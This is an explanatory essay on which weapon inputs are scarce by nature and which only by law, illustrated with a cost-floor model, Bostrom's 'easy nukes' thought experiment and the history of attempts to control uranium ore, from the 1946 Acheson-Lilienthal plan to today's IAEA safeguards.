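# Inputs Scarce by Nature and Inputs Scarce Only by Law: What Restraint on Catastrophic Weapons and Technologies Can Rest On

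## What makes an input scarce, and why does the cause matter?

Governments try to keep catastrophic weapons and technologies out of most hands, in large part by controlling what people would need to build them. Treaties restrict certain chemicals and nuclear materials. Export control laws, which require a government licence before listed goods or technology may leave a country, cover metals, machine parts and computer chips. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency keep accounts of nuclear material and visit the sites that hold it, under a system called safeguards. Each of these measures applies to an input, meaning a material, component or organism that a capability requires.

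Scarcity depends more on law for some inputs than for others. A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction and is slow and expensive for anyone to produce, licensed or not. Chemical weapons require precursors, which are chemicals used to make more dangerous or forbidden ones, and industry routinely uses some precursors for harmless purposes. If enforcement collapsed in both fields, someone trying to build a nuclear weapon would still face most of the current expense, while someone trying to make a chemical weapon might face very little.

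### Four kinds of scarcity

An input is geologically scarce when few deposits are rich enough to mine cheaply, even though most metals occur in traces almost everywhere. Physical scarcity comes from fixed properties of matter. Many elements are mixtures of isotopes, forms of one element that differ in nuclear mass but hardly at all in chemistry, and the useful isotope may be a tiny fraction of the mixture. Other materials decay too fast for anyone to store them for long.

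Scarcity is industrial when the raw materials are common but few producers can process them to the needed standard. Special alloys and advanced chips are the usual examples. The remaining kind is regulatory scarcity, where only law and its enforcement stop someone from easily making or buying the input.

We can tell the four apart by asking what would happen to an input's price, and how fast, if every law on it lapsed tomorrow. The answers below are rough expectations that follow from the definitions, not measurements.

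| Kind of scarcity | Price after the lapse | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Geological | Drops by the cost of permits and taxes, then further only if prospectors find richer deposits | Years to decades |
| Physical | Stays near the cost of separating or producing the material | No real change until somebody invents a cheaper process |
| Industrial | Buyers whom the law had shut out now pay the market price, which stays high | At once for those buyers; years before new producers compete |
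| Regulatory | Drops to the ordinary cost of manufacture | Weeks or months |

Real inputs are often scarce for several reasons at once. Fissile material is physically hard to produce, few organisations know how to run the plants, and states guard their stocks. The lapse test still helps, because it divides an input's price into the part that would disappear within months, the part that would shrink gradually as competitors learned to produce the input, and the part that would remain.

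How hard a legally restricted input is to get depends on who wants it. A licensed company pays for paperwork, while a person whom the law excludes has to risk prison and find a seller willing to break the law. Physical scarcity raises the cost of production, but that doesn't matter to a thief. Once a government has produced a stock of something rare, it has to protect that stock with guards and fences, so even the most natural kind of scarcity comes to depend on enforcement.

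Legal restrictions can also lapse without being repealed. An inspectorate without money or a state that falls apart can affect the price just as a repeal would, even though no statute has changed.

### The cost floor

A route is one complete way of reaching a capability, with its own set of inputs. For a given actor, its cost is the sum over those inputs of quantity times price, where the price has two parts:

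$$C_r = \sum_i q_i\,(p_i + t_i)$$

Here *q* is the quantity of an input, *p* is its price without any law, and *t* is the amount that law and enforcement add. The cost floor is the cost of the cheapest route open to that actor:

$$F = \min_r C_r$$

Suppose there are two routes to a capability. Route 1 costs 1,000 because it needs a naturally rare input. Route 2 needs only common inputs that cost 150, but the law adds 800, bringing the total to 950. These numbers are invented and don't describe any real material.

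| Case | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 | Cost floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law in force | 1,000 | 950 | – | 950 |
| Repeal | 1,000 | 150 | – | 150 |
| Somebody finds an unlisted substitute, law unchanged | 1,000 | 950 | 300 | 300 |
| Law adds twice as much | 1,000 | 1,750 | – | 1,000 |
| Rare input becomes ten times dearer | 10,000 | 950 | – | 950 |

With the law in force, the two routes cost nearly the same, 1,000 against 950, so today's costs alone don't show which is the sturdier barrier. The difference appears if the law is repealed, when the floor drops to 150. Substitution, or replacing a scarce or controlled input with another that serves the same purpose, lowers the floor from 950 to 300 even while the law remains in place and enforced.

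The results in the last two rows are less obvious. Doubling the amount that the law adds raises the floor by only 50, because once that amount passes 850, the naturally rare route becomes the cheaper one and stricter law on Route 2 no longer raises the floor. Making the rare input ten times as expensive does not change the floor.

Both results follow from the formula. A route's cost is the sum of its inputs' costs, so one very expensive input makes the whole route expensive, however cheap the rest are. Among the routes, only the cheapest one matters. A limit can therefore rest on nature only if *every* route contains a naturally scarce input, and the people relying on that limit have to be right about what all the routes are.

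The model is crude. It leaves out skill, organisation and time, and takes knowledge as given. It also converts the chance of arrest into a sum of money, which poorly describes someone who does not mind getting caught.

### Rare materials and free knowledge

In *Why the future doesn't need us* (April 2000), Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, wrote that building nuclear weapons had required, "at least for a time", closely protected information and raw materials so rare that they were effectively unavailable. Biological and chemical weapons programmes, he added, had tended to need large-scale activity. The technologies he feared for the new century were genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). He wrote that these would need neither large facilities nor rare materials, and that "knowledge alone will enable the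 use of them".

Joy's second difference was that a bomb explodes only once, whereas an organism or machine that copies itself can multiply from a single specimen. In terms of the cost floor, common materials push *p* towards zero, and self-replication does the same to *q*, since whoever has one specimen can grow the rest. That leaves only *t*, the part that law adds, to keep the cost up. Joy was not hopeful about applying law to ideas, because nobody has to mine or refine an idea and anybody can copy it.

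Joy proposed relinquishment, a decision not to pursue certain kinds of knowledge at all. His model was the unilateral American renunciation of biological weapons, together with the 1972 and 1993 treaties against biological and chemical arms. He looked back with regret to the 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal report, which would have given nuclear weapons work to an international agency. He conceded that checking compliance would be hard, and argued that it gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to tell from legitimate work. That argument has held up well. Civil and military nuclear technology were reasonably separable in 1945, and radioactivity is easy to measure, whereas the fields that worried Joy were commercial from the start.

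The slogan about knowledge claims too much, because people who have the knowledge still need materials, equipment and practice. The defensible version is that the materials would be too common for their price to stop anyone. Joy was also wrong about the timing in at least one of his three fields. He thought the breakthrough to "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost any product cheaply, was quite likely within twenty years, but it had not happened by the end of 2020. The hedge "at least for a time" may be the most useful phrase in the passage, since it allows that natural scarcity can end too.

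### What it would take to ban glass

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a world in which every input is common. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and he illustrates one with a counterfactual history he calls "easy nukes".

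The physicist Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. A real nuclear bomb needs fissile material, which is difficult to produce, but Bostrom imagines that Szilard had found a way to make one from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Bostrom makes clear that the physics is false, and uses the story to ask which countermeasures a government would have left.

Secrecy fails first, because Szilard can persuade colleagues to stop publishing only by telling them why, which spreads the secret further. Even without those explanations, general progress in physics soon puts the discovery within reach of any inventive student.

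Next, suppose Szilard and Albert Einstein convince President Roosevelt to ban the research. The government closes university physics departments but cannot explain why without revealing the secret. Out-of-work physicists try to guess what the danger is, and some of them guess right and cannot resist telling someone. An opponent of the ban publishes the idea in protest, a careless employee lets something slip, spies carry the idea abroad, and foreign scientists discover it on their own.

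The remaining option is to restrict the materials. The device needs all three, so the authorities need to make only one of them scarce, and Bostrom considers each in turn. Making metal scarce is unrealistic because its use is almost synonymous with civilization. A government could ban glass production and confiscate window panes, but pieces of glass would lie across the landscape for a long time. It could seize batteries and magnets, but some people would have hidden theirs beforehand.

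The political will for these measures would probably appear only after a few cities had been destroyed. Enforcement would then require well-paid informants, frequent police raids on homes, continuous digital monitoring and punishments as harsh as execution on the spot. People would abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, law and order break down, and the fighting stops only when nobody has the means to build another bomb. Even then the knowledge would survive, and people could use it again once a later society learned to make sheet glass.

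If the law restricting glass in that world were repealed, glass would cost what it costs now within days, so by the lapse test its scarcity would be entirely regulatory. Glass would also be harder to control than a typical controlled chemical, because an enormous stock was in circulation before anybody saw the danger and nearly everyone has an honest use for it. Bostrom writes more generally that restricting materials is a great way to deal with some threats, but "unavailing" where the economy needs the ingredients in too many places or where they are already everywhere.

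He then sets out the vulnerable world hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, police cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups in advance, no reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, and human motives vary widely. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

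The varied motives include those of an "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. The threat of prison adds little to *t* for them. Only intercepting them or keeping the goods out of their hands adds much. Bostrom also expects little from making such people rarer. He estimates that halving their number would lower the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent, because the number a given technology would need for disaster to follow is uncertain by several orders of magnitude, and halving covers only about a third of one.

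Bostrom therefore turns to policing and global governance. He calculates that if the cost of continuous surveillance through a wearable device fell to about $140 per person per year, the world could monitor everybody for less than 1 per cent of its output. That figure leaves out what it would be like to live under such surveillance, and Bostrom acknowledges that his paper hardly discusses the downsides.

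### Is the floor falling?

A thought experiment shows that a cost floor could collapse, but whether floors have been dropping is an empirical question. The economist Robin Hanson addressed it in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a blog post on an early version of Bostrom's paper. He granted that Bostrom does not claim the world is vulnerable. Many people in technology do claim, however, that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poisons, germs, aircraft or hacking, and Hanson had not yet seen a data series that showed this for any of them.

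Hanson added two remarks by others to the post. The writer Kevin Kelly had asserted in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. Hanson quotes this bold claim without any data. The researcher Anders Sandberg had plotted a historical index of the lethality of weapons, which climbs faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But rifles and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg reported no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

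*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth in the destructive power of the world's explosives between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s at ten-thousandfold. That figure is a worldwide total, and a few states held nearly all of that power. It does not answer Hanson, because it has no bearing on what a capability costs someone with a small budget.

More recent writing tends to support Bostrom's view but does not supply the missing series. Michael Nielsen, in *Which Future?* (2026), holds that bioengineering has now made world-changing destruction plausibly available to smaller actors at much lower cost, but he gives no figures. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes a clearer but less harmful case, in which cheap drones have begun to give non-state groups and lesser powers capabilities that only major powers used to have. According to *Preserving security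 in a world with powerful AI* (2025), AI is reducing the talent, materials and time that dangerous projects require, but at the time of writing it did not appear to let small groups seriously threaten the survival of a society. The paper also warns that this may reflect the current state of technology rather than a deep limit.

Given the published numbers, then, Hanson's doubt about a trend stands, but it is a weaker objection to the possibility that Bostrom describes. In the worked example, the floor stays at 950 until the law fails or someone finds the substitute, then falls to 300 in one step. A chart of past floors would have been flat until the day before the fall, so a flat record offers some reassurance about slow erosion but very little about discovery.

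Hanson also worries about basing the remedy on extreme and improbable scenarios. Lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law", and he fears the same is true of policy, since equally extreme scenarios can be used to argue for less governance. One such scenario could plausibly be a state with the power to confiscate every window pane.

### What the price leaves out

Cheap inputs do not amount to a working capability, and John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid base their reply to Joy, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), on this difference. They accuse him of tunnel vision because he follows a technology along its own line of development and ignores the society around it. One of their cautionary examples is nuclear power. In 1940 a physicist at Caltech promised household uranium supplies and family rockets, and as late as 1974 experts expected some 4,000 nuclear power plants in the United States by the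 end of the century. There were about 100 when Brown and Duguid wrote. Their other example is Thomas Malthus, who calculated that population would grow 256-fold by 2000. It grew about sixfold, and meanwhile his forecast had lent support to harsh laws against the poor.

Their more specific argument against Joy's fear of replication is that anything that replicates depends on its environment, and people can change environments, as they did with sanitation, health codes and the reporting of infectious disease. Laboratories also watch one another, partly out of rivalry, and protest and regulation had recently almost halted the advance of genetically modified crops.

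Some of this is now out of date. Brown and Duguid thought computer science was almost as far as ever from producing a machine with the linguistic competence of a five-year-old, and present AI models have thoroughly disproved that. A deeper problem is that many of the brakes they list are rules, monitoring and professional norms, which belong to *t* in the terms used here. Their reply shows that society can add a good deal to the cost of a dangerous route, but not that the cost would stay high if society stopped trying.

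Their point about environments is different, because an environment can make a route fail without anybody policing it. Nielsen reached a similar idea from physics in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023). He calls simple, cheap and immensely destructive technologies "recipes for ruin". At first he thought that whether they exist depends only on the laws of physics and a civilization's level of technology, but he came to think that it also depends on contingent facts. For example, whether an infection becomes a pandemic depends in part on the immunity people already have. Fire is far less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials, a fire brigade and a building code than in one without them.

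Contingent facts can protect people who have never noticed them, but they can also change. Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "friendly world hypothesis", roughly that ruinous capabilities of this sort are extremely unlikely ever to appear, and treats the two as ends of a continuum. By 2026 he preferred to ask how vulnerable the world is at a given time, with a given set of technologies and institutions. That question suits the cost floor better, because the cost floor also changes over time.

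How fast the floor moves matters as much as how far. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Nielsen says the best sceptical reply he could find is that people have always allowed innovation and dealt with problems as they arose, as they did with the Montreal Protocol after damage to the ozone layer. He accepts that this usually works, but it takes time, and he doubts that institutions will have enough if AI speeds up discovery. In the worked example, legislators can push the floor back up by adding the new substitute to the list, but the capability costs 300 until they do.

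One way to gain time would be to look for the cheap routes first. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that Bostrom's urn makes invention look like a lottery. He argues that technologies grow out of neighbouring technologies, so researchers could map these connections, identify the black balls and leave them undeveloped. Applied to the cost floor, such a map would list the routes before anyone had taken them. It would also be dangerous. Nielsen admits he is tempted to prove that a recipe for ruin exists, but thinks scientists ought to resist that temptation. When he published his 2026 talk, he removed the section on specific pandemic agents, although everything in it was already public.

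## Could control of uranium ore have stopped the spread of nuclear weapons?

In January 1946 the US State Department set up a small committee, chaired by Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson, to work out how the world might control atomic energy. A board of consultants did most of the thinking. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority (a federal power agency), led the board, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was its best-informed member. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, finished that March, argued that control was feasible because of the nature of uranium and where it lies in the ground.

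The consultants considered this possibility seventy years before Bostrom imagined a bomb made from glass. They wrote that protecting against the misuse of atomic energy would be vastly more difficult if the energy could come from "clay or iron or some other common material", and then explained why it could not come from such materials.

Nuclear reactions release energy on a large scale only in the very lightest and very heaviest elements. Light nuclei fuse in the sun, but the consultants saw no way to reproduce those conditions on earth in the foreseeable future. Heavy nuclei can split, but splitting a few releases little energy unless each split sets off others. Uranium is the only substance found in nature in any quantity that can sustain such a chain reaction, and the consultants did not expect further discoveries to change that.

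They were too pessimistic about light elements, since the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. But a hydrogen bomb needs a fission explosion to set it off, so it still depends on uranium. The main claim has held up for eighty years. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Uranium 2024* (2025) makes the same claim about power stations, stating that no kind of fission power is possible without uranium.

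The consultants also considered thorium, another heavy metal, which they described as slightly more abundant than uranium and fairly easy to split, but unable to sustain a chain reaction alone. However, someone who already had a fair amount of uranium could use it to turn thorium into explosive material. Thorium would therefore be dangerous only if some uranium escaped control. The consultants wanted rules for both metals, so that the rules for thorium could compensate for errors in controlling uranium. This was easier because the two metals sometimes occur in the same deposits.

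Finally, the consultants argued that only a limited area would need to be surveyed and guarded. They conceded that uranium and thorium are fairly widespread, but geologists believed that high concentrations form only under very special conditions. Neither metal had much commercial use at the time, so restricting them would harm few legitimate buyers, far fewer than restricting the glass in Bostrom's example.

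The consultants wanted arrangements with a reasonable prospect of working for "the next decade or two". They thought that adding another material to a working system later would be easier than setting up the system.

### Why the consultants wanted to own the mines

The consultants rejected the obvious scheme, under which each country would mine uranium and inspectors would check what it did with the metal. Ore for a power station looks the same as ore for a bomb, so an inspector at a national mine would have to judge the owner's intentions. The consultants also expected governments competing for a strategic mineral to cheat, and thought a ban backed only by good faith and inspectors might even encourage cheating.

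*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that an international agency, the Atomic Development Authority, should be the only legal owner of uranium ore. Inspectors would then only have to establish whether anyone else was mining it. Any other mine would be a "red light" as soon as it opened, even without proof that its ore was going into weapons. This is a clever design because inspectors would not have to judge anyone's intentions.

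The consultants also favoured ownership because an agency with only police duties would soon know too little to recognise new dangers, and good scientists would not want to work for it. For instance, the plants that separated uranium's isotopes were then enormous, but the consultants pointed out that no law of nature required them to be. An agency that ran mines and reactors would be among the first to learn if smaller plants became possible.

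*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* makes control of raw materials the Authority's first job and a condition for everything that followed. The consultants knew this would be hard, because a reliable geological survey of the world was a major technical problem and getting surveyors into every country was also a political one. They also acknowledged that the United States would lose its lead whatever happened. Opinions differed about how soon others would catch up, but people generally accepted that the position would change profoundly within five to twenty years.

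The step from "rich ores are rare" to "the area is limited" holds only for someone who needs rich ore. A government prepared to use poor ore has many more places to dig, but it must move far more rock, and a large mine is harder to hide than a small one. So the geology would not have made cheating impossible under the plan, but it might have made cheating conspicuous if the Authority's surveyors could get into the country.

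The plan was never tried, so nobody learned whether it would have worked. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present it to the United Nations, and Baruch altered it before doing so in June 1946. His main change was that no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union replied that the world should first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's version by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet agreement, and by the end of the decade the talks had failed.

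### Buying up the world's ore

The US and British governments had meanwhile been trying to corner the world's uranium ore for themselves. In June 1944 they created the Combined Development Trust to buy it, chaired by General Leslie Groves, who directed the American bomb project. Groves also sat on Acheson's committee, and so took part in the plan to share the world's uranium as well.

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) describes how the Trust worked. Groves first had to find out where uranium was, so a secret research office went through tens of thousands of documents, most of them in foreign languages, and compiled information on more than fifty countries. Tens of millions of dollars passed through a bank account in Groves's name, hidden from Congress. In 1945 the Trust persuaded Belgium to grant it exclusive rights to the output of the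 Shinkolobwe mine in the Congo, the richest source known, and the Brazilian and Dutch governments agreed to keep their uranium and thorium from the Soviet Union.

On 3 December 1945 Groves reported the results to the secretary of war, Robert Patterson. His memo, which the State Department later published as *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* (1945), divides the world's uranium by how much it would cost to obtain.

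| Uranium source | Held by the Trust countries or the British Empire | Held by others |
|---|---|---|
| Current output of countries already producing | 97% | 3% |
| Large lower-grade deposits fit for early commercial development | 60% (South Africa) | 40% (Sweden) |
| Large low-grade deposits usable in ten years or more, if cost does not matter | 35% (United States and India) | 65% (Russia and Argentina) |

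The first figure is famous and is often misquoted. The museum's own page gives it as 97 per cent of the world's uranium ore, but Groves was writing about the output of existing mines, not all the ore in the ground. With each row of his table, the buyer cares less about cost and the Trust controls a smaller share.

Groves wrote that there was "no possibility" of complete commercial and political control over uranium and thorium, and called all his figures rough approximations. He still thought the Trust countries were in a strong position. He considered Russian resources far inferior and probably unavailable unless "costs of production are completely disregarded".

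### The Soviet Union disregards the cost

At first the Soviet Union was as short of uranium as Groves hoped. In *Soviet uranium boosters*, the historian Robynne Mellor (2021) traces the shortage to the 1917 revolution, which got rid of private prospectors and left scientists to look for radioactive minerals on top of their research. The scientists needed more uranium to discover a use for it, but the state would not pay for more until they had shown a use. Nearly all the known deposits were in Central Asia, in poor and scattered ores, and extracting uranium from them cost ten times as much as extracting any other metal. At the end of 1940 the scientists had 1.5 tons of uranium.

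Stalin began to take the bomb seriously in 1942, but a large search for uranium in 1943 and 1944 found nothing new. The secret police then took over the mines and worked them with prisoners from the labour camps. In the spring of 1945 the police could still count only 430 tons of available ore.

The Soviet Union eased its shortage with uranium from territory that the Red Army had occupied. Czechoslovakia had the old mines at Jáchymov, the one important known source that Groves had not secured during the war, and the Soviet zone of Germany had more uranium. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, these two countries provided most of the early Soviet supply while the Soviet Union built roads and mines at its own remote deposits. By 1948 it was mining enough uranium for industrial-scale work, and it tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

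The company Wismut turned southern East Germany into the third-largest uranium mining province in the world, after the United States and Canada, according to the WISE Uranium Project, an environmental group that follows uranium mining. The public could learn little about the mining until 1988, when the activist Michael Beleites published an underground report. Western intelligence services knew more, but the secrecy suggests a weakness in the "red light" of the 1946 plan, because even a very large mine is an obvious signal only to people who are free to go and look.

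Prewar geology also gave little idea of how much ore would be found. In June 1947 American analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserve. *The Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023), an archive's summary of a later assessment, estimates that by the end of 1960 the Soviet Union had probably obtained around 130,000 tonnes of recoverable uranium from its own territory and its satellites. That is nearly fifty times the 1947 total, though both figures are estimates made by outsiders.

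### What the belief in scarce ore did to the forecasts

The 1947 figures come from Donald Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005), a study of why American intelligence expected the Soviet test much later than it happened. Steury remarks that the forecasts became more precise but less accurate. In October 1946, analysts in the body that became the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates predicted a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 they doubted that there would be one before 1953 and thought one before 1951 almost impossible. In July 1948 they gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable, and they repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the test.

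The error centred on uranium. The analysts knew little about Soviet laboratories but thought they could work out how much ore the Soviet Union had from prewar geological surveys. The United States had almost all the ore that was at least half uranium, while the Soviet Union often had to use ore that was 1 or 2 per cent uranium. Western governments also restricted exports of equipment for processing it. From this, the analysts concluded that Soviet progress had to be slow. British intelligence, relying mainly on the same shortage, forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951.

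Better evidence was available. A source at a chemical works in the Soviet zone of Germany reported that it was sending the Soviet Union huge quantities of an industrial material so pure that it could only be for processing uranium. Shipping papers and wartime aerial photographs supported his report. Calculations from the shipments implied that the Soviet Union had far more uranium than it was thought to have. In June 1947 the analysts noticed the contradiction, but they wrongly trusted the estimate of reserves over the evidence from the shipments. They wrote that the estimated reserves could not support a project of that size, and that the best information indicated that the programme was going badly.

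I would not blame the geology alone, and neither does Steury.

The analysts also based their timetable on the American project, which left out what the Soviet Union gained from spies, from German scientists and from knowing that a bomb would work. But they discounted the other evidence because they were confident in the ore figures. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memo to President Truman, admitted that earlier estimates of Soviet uranium had been too low. It therefore raised the number of bombs expected by 1955, but kept mid-1953 as the most probable date of the first one.

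Other estimates were no better. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) describes a consensus among American officials, soldiers and scientists that 1953 was the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb, which was almost four years too late. Groves told Congress it would take twenty years, according to Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon*, a blog post on the historian Michael Gordin's book about the period. The post also says that the Soviet Union had 40 per cent of the world's known uranium reserves. That is hard to reconcile with Mellor's account of the shortage, unless the figure includes the kind of poor ore that Groves had put in his last category.

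The shortage probably did slow the Soviet programme. Mellor writes that it stalled progress in the first years after the war, and Steury agrees that it was a real handicap. Nobody can say how many months it added, because so much else was happening at once, but the shortage had largely ended by 1948. The Trust may have been worth its money as a way to delay the Soviets, but it was a mistake to treat that delay as guaranteed by geology.

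### Rich ore and total abundance

Uranium is one of the more common elements in the earth's crust and is found in rock, soil, seawater and even ordinary plants, according to the US Geological Survey's *Uranium* (2025). The Vietnamese chemicals group Vinachem gives its average abundance in the continental crust as 2.8 parts per million. But places where natural processes have concentrated it are rare.

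The difference is easiest to see in the amount of material someone must process. If a source contains a fraction *g* of uranium by weight, extracting a tonne of uranium means processing at least 1/*g* tonnes of the source, and more in practice because no process recovers all the uranium.

| Source | Uranium content | Least material per tonne of uranium |
|---|---|---|
| Richest ore of the 1940s | 50% or more | 2 tonnes or less |
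| Poor ore used by the Soviet Union | 1–2% | 50–100 tonnes |
| Phosphate rock from two African deposits | 130–446 parts per million | 2,200–7,700 tonnes |
| Average continental crust | 2.8 parts per million | about 360,000 tonnes |
| Seawater | about 3 parts per billion | about 330 million tonnes |

The Trust mostly guarded the ore in the top row of the table. Ore in the next row took at least 25 times as much work, a serious burden for a mining company but evidently one that Stalin could bear.

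Commercial estimates of uranium supply leave out the lower rows of the table. About every two years, the Nuclear Energy Agency and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publish a survey called the Red Book. World Nuclear News' *Red Book confident on uranium resources to meet future growth* (2026) reports the latest total, which is more than 8.1 million tonnes in identified deposits at the start of 2025, recoverable for less than $260 per kilogram. At the 2024 mining rate of 61,924 tonnes a year, that would last about 130 years.

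The total of identified resources depends on the price and on how much exploration has been done. Mines produced more than 116,000 tonnes in 2023 and 2024, yet identified resources rose 2.1 per cent from the previous edition, while spending on exploration and mine development reached $1.8 billion. The distribution of known uranium is also very different from the one in Groves's memo. Australia, which he did not mention, has 28 per cent of the resources recoverable at up to $130 per kilogram, and the United States has 1 per cent, according to World Nuclear Association's *Supply of Uranium*. Kazakhstan and Russia together have about 22 per cent, in a region where Soviet geologists had found almost nothing promising by 1941.

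The American Nuclear Society's *Latest Red Book stresses need for boosts in uranium development* (2025) reports projections in which growing demand uses up the identified uranium deposits between the 2080s and the 2110s. But these projections are for a world with many power reactors, which need far more uranium than a weapons programme does.

Phosphate rock, the raw material of most fertiliser, would be the next place to look for uranium. Vinachem, a fertiliser producer, estimates that the world's phosphate reserves contain nearly 6.3 million tonnes of uranium, and that some commercial phosphate mines have higher concentrations than working uranium mines in Namibia. Vinachem has an interest in making this source sound attractive, but American plants did recover uranium from phosphate commercially until low prices made it unprofitable in the 1990s. Almost nobody does so today.

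The oceans hold much more uranium. *Extraction of uranium from seawater* (2016) estimates 4.5 billion tonnes, some 550 times the Red Book's identified resources. Researchers have collected small amounts with absorbent fibres. According to the IAEA's *Uranium*, success would provide a virtually unlimited supply, but the method cannot yet compete with cheap uranium from ordinary mines. An older World Nuclear News article, *The sea is the key to uranium bounty*, put the cost at perhaps $260 per pound, against about $20 at the most economic mines. Nobody has built a full-scale plant, so the real cost could be much higher.

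### What a buyer who ignores cost has to pay

Paying thirteen times the price of the cheapest uranium would ruin an electricity company's fuel budget, but it would matter much less to a weapons programme, because ore is a small part of the total cost. By the beginning of 1947 the Manhattan Project had spent about $28 million on raw uranium materials, out of some $2 billion in all. If the ore had cost ten times as much, the total would have risen by about an eighth.

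That calculation somewhat understates uranium's share of the cost for other buyers. The Manhattan Project had access to the richest ore in the world, some of it already mined and stored in a warehouse on Staten Island, and poor ore costs more both to dig and to process. Uranium must have made up a larger share of the Soviet programme's burden, much of it in prisoners' ruined health and deaths, which no budget recorded. But the basic proportion still explains why Groves's position was weaker than 97 per cent suggests. The consultants were right that every known route to a nuclear weapon includes uranium. In the cost floor, however, uranium's natural price, *p*, is so low beside the other items that even a large increase hardly raises the total.

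Time limits the supply of uranium ore more than money does, because a new mine takes years to open even when the owner has unlimited funds. During the Cold War, the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy reported that plenty of uranium ore was in sight. Time magazine quoted its conclusion that the military could have as many bombs as it thought necessary, after "several years of 'lead time'". The geological limit therefore only delays a determined government. It hardly matters to a small group, which would fail to turn ore into fissile material long before it ran out of ore.

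### Where safeguards begin

The system that later developed under the IAEA is almost the reverse of the 1946 plan. Countries and companies own their mines, any state may open one, and the strictest controls come later in the process. Under the standard agreement for states without nuclear weapons, which dates from the early 1970s, full accounting and inspection begin when uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched (enriching raises the share of the useful isotope). Ore is not covered by that accounting. A state generally has to report imports and exports of material between these two stages, such as the concentrate that mines sell, unless the material is for non-nuclear purposes.

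The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that the IAEA introduced in 1997, extends reporting to the mines, but only for states that accept it. Those states must declare where their uranium mines and concentration plants are, whether they are operating and roughly how much they could produce in a year. They must also declare their thorium concentration plants, which recalls the consultants' worry about leaks. The IAEA can request access to a particular mine and ask for its actual output, but the state does not have to keep detailed accounts of the material there.

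One practical reason to concentrate on the later stages is that there are fewer sites to watch. USGS lists 17 countries that produced uranium in 2023, but only five operating conversion plants worldwide, which prepare concentrate for enrichment. Watching a few plants closely is easier than weighing ore at every mine, particularly where uranium is a by-product of gold or copper mining. Mine declarations still give inspectors a figure to compare with the amount of material found at later stages. If inspectors find a mine that a state should have declared but did not, this is close to the consultants' "red light", but only because the state concealed the mine, since opening one is now legal.

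## Which isotopes are scarce by physics, and does that scarcity enforce itself?

Uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction, makes up only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, or about seven kilograms per tonne of pure metal. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which can't sustain one. The proportion is practically the same in rich ore, poor ore and seawater, so getting natural uranium from a different source doesn't provide a higher share of uranium-235.

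Ordinary refining hardly separates isotopes either. Refiners usually remove impurities from a metal by chemistry, which depends on an atom's electrons, and every isotope of an element has the same number of electrons. Today's commercial enrichment plants use centrifuges, which exploit the very slight difference in mass between isotopes, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026).

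Plutonium, the other main fissile material, occurs in nature only in traces. So does tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that most of the long-established nuclear powers use to make their warheads more powerful. To get more than traces of either, governments have to make it in nuclear reactors.

Overcoming the natural scarcity of fissile material is expensive even when no law forbids it, because a newcomer needs a separation plant or a reactor. Producing fissile material took about four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's budget. In *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, Friess, Kütt and colleagues describe the material as essential for every type of nuclear explosive, from the first bombs to modern thermonuclear weapons, so every known route to a nuclear explosive requires a naturally scarce input.

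All of this applies to a newcomer who has to produce the material. A government that already owns some has paid that price.

### Material that already exists

The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, estimates in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) that the world had about 1,810 tonnes of weapon-usable material at the beginning of 2025. This material consists of highly enriched uranium, in which a plant has greatly raised the share of uranium-235, and separated plutonium, which a plant has extracted from used reactor fuel.

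| Material | World stock | In weapons or available for them | Not available for weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium | 1,240 tonnes | 1,100 tonnes | 140 tonnes |
| Separated plutonium | 570 tonnes | 140 tonnes | 430 tonnes |

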